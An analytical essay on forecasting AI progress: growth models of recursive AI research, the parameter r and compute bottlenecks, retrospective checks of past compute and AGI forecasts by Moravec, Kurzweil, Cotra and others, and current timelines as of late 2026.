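In this model, the growth rate has doubled by the time computers contribute as much as people, and computing speed becomes infinite one original doubling time later. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled, mostly because of AI, is no reason to expect infinite computing speed within months. Moravec called the assumption that speed grows exponentially with knowledge "surely too optimistic", since new ideas often make old ones obsolete. But much weaker assumptions, such as V = e^(√W), still led to a singularity. It disappeared only when speed was proportional to knowledge, as in Kurzweil's first equation.

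### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil's argument in *Technology Review*. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces the main passages from both sides. Allen and Greaves pointed out that the law of accelerating returns is an extrapolation, and that such laws "work until they don't". They also argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because human-level AI needs better software, which they thought required a scientific understanding of human cognition.

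They expected that understanding to come slowly because of a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example of the brain, where scientists find more variation the more closely they look, so each advance reveals more that they don't understand.

Kurzweil replied within a week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book. He makes three main points. First, the laws of thermodynamics are reliable even though they too emerge from unpredictable events, the movements of individual particles. Second, computing continued with another technology after vacuum tubes stopped shrinking. Third, the brain can't be endlessly complicated, because the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information, so the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections must consist largely of repeated patterns.

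The genome argument limits how long a description of the brain's design has to be, but not how hard that description is to find, just as a twenty-character password is short but hard to guess. The comparison with thermodynamics is also weak, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the statistics of its particles, but nobody has derived a rate of technical progress from the behaviour of researchers.

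Developers later built capable AI without understanding or copying the brain, contrary to Allen and Greaves's most specific claim. Their general point, that research gets harder as it advances, doesn't depend on that claim. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) objected that they gave no comparable measures of progress, which makes it hard to tell whether slow progress is too slow. Economists have since measured how much harder research on computer chips has become.

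### How much harder chip research became

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the 2017 working paper, they estimated the number of researchers from spending, by adding up research budgets at 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers and dividing by the wage of skilled workers. Other choices of which budgets to count gave increases of 8 to 26 times. They also assumed that density doubled every two years throughout the period, so any slowdown in Moore's law would make the fall in research productivity larger.

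The number 18 sounds worse than it is. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so it's hardly surprising that the next doubling took some 25 times as many researchers (the figure it uses). Bloom and colleagues' own model supports this objection. With *A* for chip density and *S* for research effort,

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

where α is a constant and β measures how quickly research gets harder. They estimated β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the US economy as a whole, so chips had unusually mild diminishing returns.

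But even mild diminishing returns add up. With β = 0.2 and research effort held at its 1971 level, this formula gives a 1,000-fold increase in density by 2014 instead of about 3 million-fold, with each doubling taking eight years by then. Moore's law lasted because the industry kept hiring researchers, since better chips didn't produce more of them by themselves. If AI can do research, better technology adds researchers and makes the feedback loop much stronger.

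### AI that does AI research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. More efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. Whether progress speeds up depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles:

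software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so the time needed changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and if r is 0.7, each takes 35% more. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. The table shows how long software takes to improve 32-fold (five doublings) and 1,024-fold (ten doublings) if the first doubling takes one month, as in Forethought's examples.

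| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 32-fold improvement | 1,024-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 2.6 years | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35× | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1× | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89× | 4 months | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71× | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |

Even when r is below 1 and software progress slows over time, it can be fast at first. At r = 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first year. When r is above 1, the formula gives infinite progress in finite time (about nine months at r = 1.2), so it must stop being accurate at some point. Forethought expects r to fall towards zero as software approaches physical limits but sees no reason why those limits should lie just above human ability.

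### Estimates of r

Most of the available estimates come from Epoch AI, which compared efficiency gains in several fields with the growth in research effort. Forethought collects them:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 1.1 |
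| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Graphics processors, 2006–2022 | about 5 |
| Computer hardware over the long run | about 7 |

The hardware figures are consistent with Bloom and colleagues' result, because r is simply 1/β, and a β of 0.2 gives 5.

The estimates for software are much less certain. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in a field, but their average quality may have changed. The image-recognition estimate is for the compute needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. Forethought therefore adjusts the numbers by judgment. It raises r by up to a factor of two for improvements made after training, and possibly by another factor of two for new capabilities, which gives a range of 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to 0.5 to 2 because hardware would be fixed.

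That last range covers every row of the earlier table, from 85 years for a thousandfold improvement to about three months. The model shows what an explosion would require, but the data don't come close to establishing whether those conditions hold. The ablation experiments suggest that much of the gain from past algorithms depended on larger training runs. If so, r with fixed hardware belongs in the lower part of the range.

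Felten described an even weaker loop on the Princeton CITP blog. If machines' skill at designing machines rises only in proportion to the logarithm of their intelligence, as chess ratings rise with the logarithm of computing power, then intelligence grows with time *T* like T × log(T), barely faster than a straight line. Felten found this kind of diminishing return very plausible for machine design. But the result, like the chess record, depends on the choice of scale. The r model at least measures a definite quantity, the amount of computing needed for a given job.

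### The compute bottleneck

If AI supplied unlimited research labour but the number of chips stayed fixed, the extra researchers might mostly wait for their turn to run experiments. How much they could achieve depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for research speed is

speed = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

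*L* is research labour and *E* is experimental compute, both set to 1 at today's level, and *a* is the weight of labour. If σ is below 1 and compute stays fixed, speed can never exceed (1 − a)^(1/ρ), however much labour there is. At σ = 1 the formula becomes L^a × E^(1−a), which has no upper limit. With a labour weight of 0.55, the one in Greenblatt's formula, the results are:

| σ | 2.5× the labour | 10× | 1,000× | Upper limit |
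|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5× | 2.0× | 2.2× | 2.2× |
| 0.8 | 1.6× | 3.0× | 11× | 24× |
| 1 | 1.7× | 3.5× | 45× | none |
| 1.25 | 1.7× | 4.0× | 130× | none |

At Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times the labour, the four rows are almost the same, so the speed-up METR measured at Anthropic is compatible with all of them. A small error in σ matters little today but could change the results enormously once AI does most of the research.

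Published estimates of labour's weight vary widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* sets it to zero, so only compute matters in its main model. Its appendix cites Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimate of about 0.67 for OpenAI, above Greenblatt's 0.55. Both positive weights are used in formulas that fix σ at 1, which assumes there is no hard cap.

Even without a cap, fixed compute makes an explosion harder. Doubling AI labour multiplies research effort by only 2^a, where a is the labour weight, so progress accelerates only if a × r is greater than 1. If a is 0.67, r has to exceed 1.5, and if a is 0.55, r has to exceed 1.8. The estimate of r for image recognition, 1.4, would be too low in both cases, as would the roughly 0.95 implied by Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI.

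Forethought's main reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If training a model of a given ability takes half the compute, researchers can run twice as many such experiments on the same chips. If this holds for all experiments, experimental capacity grows along with labour, and r again needs only to exceed 1. AI companies can also extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Large numbers of capable AI researchers could also find bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early.

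This reply works for experiments at a fixed level of ability, but not for research that has to test ideas at the scale of the largest models. If such a test takes a tenth of a company's chips for a month, it will still take that much after algorithms improve, because the company will train a better model with the same compute. The dispute is therefore about how often the results of small experiments hold for large models. One reason to think they often don't is that some methods, possibly including the Transformer, look mediocre at small scale but excellent at large scale.

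Training time is another obstacle. If every generation of AI needs a new training run of several months, each cycle of the loop takes at least that long. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. A 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. This trade-off would make each generation's improvement smaller and delay an explosion, but it wouldn't prevent one.

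### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker took the opposite approach to Forethought in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published in November 2025. They assumed that compute drives everything and worked out what happens if it grows more slowly. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of something that quadruples each year means that it doubles instead. The derivation has three steps:

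1. A model's time horizon depends on effective compute. The growth rate of the horizon is therefore ε × (growth rate of training compute + growth rate of algorithms), where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when compute rises 1%.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, and ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of algorithms settles at a fixed multiple of it, λ/β.
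3. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate *g*, the growth rate of the horizon is ε × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so in this model ε must have been constant. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of time horizons.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods are the same and only compute differs. The relationship between compute and horizon was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude. They estimated ε at about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. But they tested only two families, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

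Better price-performance accounted for about 30% of the growth in the speed of leading AI supercomputers. If price-performance had stopped improving while spending grew as before, compute would have grown at 70% of its old rate. Under the model, a time horizon that doubled every seven months would then have doubled every ten.

The paper's own forecast assumes that chips keep improving at the usual rate but growth in spending slows. It uses OpenAI's projections of its own budget, in which compute growth stays near its old pace until about 2028 and then drops. The paper forecasts that AI will complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the same milestone comes seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the flattening in the Llama and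 Qwen data is real, even the ability to complete one-week tasks is delayed by seven years instead of two.

The second step includes no researchers, human or artificial. This rules out a software-only feedback loop by assumption, as the paper acknowledges, so its forecasts can't serve as evidence against one. When the appendix adds labour, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the appendix counts only OpenAI's staff, whose number was growing 1.6-fold a year. If AI made the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year, the same formula implies that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only about 30%.

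Later evidence fits poorly with the paper's assumption that only compute matters. Under that assumption, the pace of progress can't double unless compute growth does too, yet METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up and attributed most of it to AI's help with research. Time horizons also grew faster after 2023 than before, without a clear rise in the growth rate of training compute.

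Part of the model could still be right if progress depends on compute for experiments. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose nearly fivefold in a year, even though most of its released models used modest training runs. Some of the gain that METR attributes to AI may have required the extra experiments this spending paid for. The assumption that labour doesn't matter at all now looks wrong, but evidence from an AI company whose stock of chips is growing fast can't show how far AI researchers would get without that growth.

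### Feedback through chips and factories

In practice, hardware would not stay fixed. AI can help design better chips, and revenue from AI can pay for more of them. Research also has higher returns in hardware than in software. If AI did all chip research and r were 5, each doubling of price-performance would take 43% less time than the last.

That calculation leaves out manufacturing. A finished design still has to become a working chip in a data centre, and Nvidia's last two generations went on sale a little over a year apart. If every generation doubles price-performance and takes at least a year to build and install, progress can't exceed one doubling a year, however quickly AI completes the design work. For progress to accelerate, each generation would have to bring a larger jump than the last, or AI would have to speed up manufacturing too.

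New manufacturing processes take even longer. TSMC needed more than two years to move from N3E to N2, for a modest gain in density. Building more factories is no faster, as the memory shortage shows. But better software can run on every existing chip as soon as it is ready, so most models of very fast acceleration leave hardware out.

Higher spending can take effect sooner, as long as factories have spare capacity, and spending is the source of acceleration in Kurzweil's equations. But AI capital spending is already close to 1% of world output. If it kept growing 70% a year, it would equal today's world output in under nine years. Spending can keep growing that fast for long only if AI also makes the economy grow much faster.

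## Forecasts of compute and how they turned out

Enough time has passed to check several forecasts that depended on how fast chips would improve. These forecasts gave numbers and dates, so they can be proven wrong, unlike a growth model, which can fit almost any future with the right assumptions.

### Brain-scale computers

In a 1998 paper, Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and predicted that cheap machines would reach this during the 2020s. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2023.

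Nvidia's Rubin chip, at its estimated price of $55,000, performs about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ 4-bit operations per second for every $1,000. At that rate, Moravec's level of arithmetic costs about $160, although a 4-bit multiplication is much simpler than the instructions he counted. Kurzweil's level costs about $31,000. If computing per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, Kurzweil's level will cost $1,000 in about 2035, twelve years later than he forecast.

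Memory did much worse. At one megabyte per MIPS, Moravec's machine needs 100 terabytes of memory, which costs about $1.5 million at the average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026. Even at 25 cents per gigabit, a typical price before the shortage, that much memory would have cost $200,000.

AI companies connected thousands of expensive chips instead of waiting for a brain's worth of computing to become as cheap as Kurzweil had forecast. His date for human-level AI, 2029, could therefore still prove right even though his hardware forecast was wrong.

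### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published Bio Anchors, a forecast that many later ones build on. She first estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She based her estimates on biological quantities, such as the computing power of a human brain and all the computation that animal brains performed over the course of evolution. She then forecast chip prices, spending and algorithms to estimate when a developer could afford that much compute. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

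Cotra's hardware assumptions proved fairly accurate. Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, so each dollar would buy 32% more every year. Epoch measured annual growth of 33% for 2006–2021 and 49% for 2023–2025. For 2025, Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion and that each dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, which implies a run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest known run that year, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10²⁶.

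Part of that match is probably luck, because Cotra's two original errors were in opposite directions. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that by 2022 she had raised her figure for operations per dollar nearly tenfold and thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 less likely.

Cotra's forecast failed mainly on algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, uses John Crox's comparison of her inputs with Epoch's later data. She expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 30% a year, but it tripled each year. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she forecast. Her main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet result, but she assumed slower progress than they had found because transformative AI seemed a harder target than classifying images. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms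 than on any other part of the model.

The review puts transformative AI about twelve orders of magnitude of compute away. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that distance in 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover it in 12. When Crox put Epoch's figures into a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's model, the model's forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

Nobody can check the 2050 date yet. The corrected 2030 date is uncertain, since estimates of algorithmic progress range from almost nothing to 50-fold a year. The chip forecast was good, but the date still moved by more than a decade because of an input that has little to do with transistors. This answers an old objection from the blogger nostalgebraist, who had argued that Cotra's model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue.

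### A tournament that asked about compute

A 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute is the closest thing to an expert survey on these inputs. It recruited 89 experts on catastrophic risks and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Too few of the experts specialized in AI for a separate analysis, and only about 30 superforecasters answered each question about compute.

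The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Hadshar reports that, by Epoch's estimates, the cost had already passed that figure in 2023. The superforecasters also expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years after 2024, which is growth of about 9% a year. Epoch's two estimates of actual growth in training costs are 2.4-fold and 3.5-fold a year.

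Many of the superforecasters estimated current costs and added a modest margin. Some used outdated prices, so they predicted that chips would cost more in the future than they already did. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI. However, they expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, and were closer to the truth. They predicted that the compute needed for a fixed image-recognition task would halve every 1.6 years.

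### Predictions of a slowdown

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in 2022 that the past decade's growth in training compute could not last. Training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models congested the connections between processors. CSET expected researchers to rely more on better algorithms and on specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

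Compute stopped doubling every 3.4 months, its fastest rate of growth. But CSET's own example, a 600,000-fold rise between 2012 and 2020, works out to about 5.3-fold a year, and Epoch estimates about fivefold a year since 2020, so by that measure growth hardly slowed for several years. CSET's forecast about algorithms seems to have held up better. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fairly modest training runs, yet capabilities kept rising, though more in general-purpose models than in specialized ones.

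Sarah Constantin's 2023 article in Asterisk included a much more pessimistic scenario. At the time, a large training run took about six months, including 2.5 months spent moving data to and from memory. Constantin assumed that developers would let that time double at most, and that memory bandwidth would keep growing at about 19% a year, its rate over the previous twenty years. Under these assumptions, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, which she described as a world that gets GPT-5 in 2040.

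In 2025, Grok 4 exceeded the compute limit forecast for 2040, using about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. OpenAI also released GPT-5 that year, though the name is weak evidence of its scale.

The scenario did not occur because developers bought more chips, which also gave them more bandwidth. Constantin knew that high-bandwidth memory could help but pointed out that it cost $120 per gigabyte, compared with $3 for ordinary DRAM. AI companies paid the higher price. This was one of several scenarios she considered. She thought compute could grow 100- to 1,000-fold by 2030 if memory limits loosened tenfold. She also wrote that the end of scaling might bring an AI winter or an acceleration from less predictable sources.

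### Transformative AI by 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders, an OpenAI engineer with a doctorate in applied physics, listed ten things that would have to happen for AI to do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. They gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities to get a 0.4% chance of such AI by 2043.

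The lowest of the paper's ten probabilities, 16%, was that running costs would fall far enough. The paper forecast that hardware would improve by no more than about 100-fold in 15 years, or 36% a year. That annual rate is close to Epoch's long-run figure, though the recent rate of 49% would give about 400-fold over the same period.

Their estimate of the computing required matters far more. They put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, at least a million times Moravec's figure, and at 36% growth a year, a millionfold increase takes 45 years. Current models use much less. A model with 450 billion active parameters, one outsider's guess for Anthropic's Opus 4, would perform about 4.5 × 10¹³ operations per second when writing 50 tokens a second. That is roughly two million times less than the low end of their range. Claude Opus 4.5 could already complete about half of the tasks that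 take experts five hours. Replacing all human work may need more computing than that, but the brain was a poor guide to how much computing these tasks require.

Slow progress in chips also doesn't fully explain the 0.4% estimate. If the cost step and the step of building enough chips and power plants (46%) were both certain, the estimate would rise to only 5.4%. It would remain low because of doubts about algorithms, learning speed and robots, and risks such as war and regulation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number.

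| Forecast | Hardware assumption | Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | A brain needs 10¹⁴ instructions/s and 100 terabytes | Cheap machines match it in the 2020s | Right for arithmetic, wrong so far for memory |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | A brain needs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations/s | $1,000 buys it by about 2023 | About $31,000 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Compute price halves every 2.5 years; $1 billion run in 2025 | Transformative AI, median 2050 | Chips about right, algorithms far too slow; date open |
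| CSET, 2022 | Cost, chip supply and processor links limit training | Growth in training compute slows | 3.4-month doubling ended, but growth stayed near fivefold a year |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Compute price halves every 4.1 years | Largest run costs $35 million by 2024 | Passed by 2023 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | At most about 100-fold improvement in 15 years | 0.4% chance of transformative AI by 2043 | Chips slightly ahead; date open |
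| Constantin, 2023 | Memory bandwidth grows about 19% a year | Threefold compute growth by 2030, GPT-5 in 2040 | About 25-fold by 2025, GPT-5 in 2025 |

The forecasters who erred most on the pessimistic side did so because they underestimated how much companies would spend and how fast algorithms would improve. Several of them were roughly right about chips.

### Physical limits to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times GPT-4. The study estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

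| Constraint | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips available for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

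Latency is the delay while data passes through a model's layers, which have to run in order. Developers can make up for the delay by processing more text at each step, but beyond some batch size the extra text improves the model less. A very large training run therefore needs a minimum number of steps, however many chips it has.

Power was the tightest constraint. Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 H100s needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A training run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, 8-bit numbers by a factor of 2 and longer runs by a factor of 3, or 24 in total. The 2030 run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

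Early evidence suggests that efficiency is improving faster than the study assumed. Epoch AI finds that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single data center has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Capacity per watt at the record sites has therefore grown about 43% a year, compared with the study's 28%.

The study's assumption that a company could put up to 80% of its AI capacity into one training run also looks too generous. Epoch AI later estimated that training, experiments and inference each use roughly a third of AI power. If one run gets a third of the leading company's capacity, the study's central estimate of 8 gigawatts for that run drops to a little over 3, about half of what the run needs.

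Chip supply seems to be on course. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 500 million in 2029, and a fifth of that would meet the study's central estimate of 100 million for one training run. It is less clear from the known training runs whether their compute is on course. It would have to grow threefold a year to get from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. If no run uses more compute than Grok 4 before 2027, the required growth will be 4.5-fold a year.

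Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a follow-up from September 2025, still forecast that exponential growth would last until 2030. The most likely reasons for a break from the trend were a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of AI research.

### Lead times and spending after 2027

That same month, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* was more pessimistic. Investors don't know what a thousandfold larger system would earn, so they prefer to expand in steps and check the returns each time. But larger steps take longer to build:

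| What a developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

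On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and at its growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, its compute would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI expected this to happen in about 2035 instead, because lead times grow longer and add up from one expansion to the next. As a counterexample, it cited xAI, which built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when such projects usually take one to two years.

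Spending has sped up so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This counts against a slowdown in 2026, but it isn't a fair test of the longer forecast, because a company can grow quickly for a while by renting data centers that others have already built.

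Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. If their spending keeps tripling or quadrupling each year while capital spending by the big cloud companies grows 70% a year, the two labs will need all the new capacity within about two years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's.

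Funding may also become harder to obtain. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending at five large cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they would increasingly have to fund further growth from savings, lenders or shareholders. In a case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing probably wouldn't be the immediate limit.

Lengthening training runs can't add to compute growth for much longer either. Epoch AI found that run length had grown 1.4-fold a year and expected it to reach about nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that make little economic sense, partly because better methods appear before they finish. If run length stopped growing, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

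*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, forecasts the sharpest slowdown. It expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly on a logarithmic scale after 2027–2029. Fivefold growth would become 1.5- to 1.7-fold growth, little more than better chips would provide at constant spending. The post also expects natural text to run out at about the same time. It says that a rise in compute like the one in the six years after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years.

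### Current timelines

The shortest prominent timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

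The model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) sets a level of effective compute at which AI can fully replace human programmers, then estimates when developers will reach it. The November change, however, came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic, which implied that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Among the model runs that matched it, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

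Lifland and colleagues recognize that a model that gave the actual outcome less than a 4% chance needs fixing, but they haven't yet settled on an explanation. Their forecast dates have also shifted a lot. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had, largely because they had become less optimistic about AI speeding up research. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Chips changed far too little in eleven months to explain these shifts.

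Other forecasts have also moved earlier, but by less. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026). DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gives "minimal AGI" a 65% chance before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

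The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. His longstanding doubt was more about learning than about chips. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalls arguing for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn.

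Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch and now at the automation company Mechanize, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Both agreed that the difference isn't huge.

### Why the same hardware trends give different dates

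Erdil and Matthew Barnett both worked at Epoch and knew the same data on chips and spending, but they disagreed when they debated in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. Erdil expected AI to transform the economy in 30 to 35 years or more and Barnett in 10 to 15, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. They differed over how much harder it is to build an AI that can act competently on its own than one that excels at particular tasks. Erdil's 2040 median is much earlier than his forecast in the debate, so he has evidently changed his mind too.

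Compute trends show how much compute developers will have but not how much they need, so they can't settle such a question. A coming slowdown widens the disagreement. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year until the end of 2029 and then 2.15-fold a year, which is a third as fast on a logarithmic scale.

| Further effective compute required, from the end of 2026 | Date reached |
|---|---|
| 100× | end of 2028 |
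| 10,000× | end of 2032 |
| 10 million× | end of 2041 |

Longer lead times barely affect the forecast if AI needs 100 times more compute, but if it needs 10 million times more, most of the wait comes after the slowdown begins. Without the slowdown, the forecast dates for these two requirements would be five years apart instead of thirteen.

The second disagreement is over whether AI researchers can make up for scarce chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there's a good chance they can, at least for a time. If so, the slow period after 2029 in this example might not happen.

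People also forecast different things. Fully automating the economy requires robots, but replacing the researchers at one company with AI does not. Erdil and Kokotajlo's predictions for 2027 differ enough to be a useful test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects robots that fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam.
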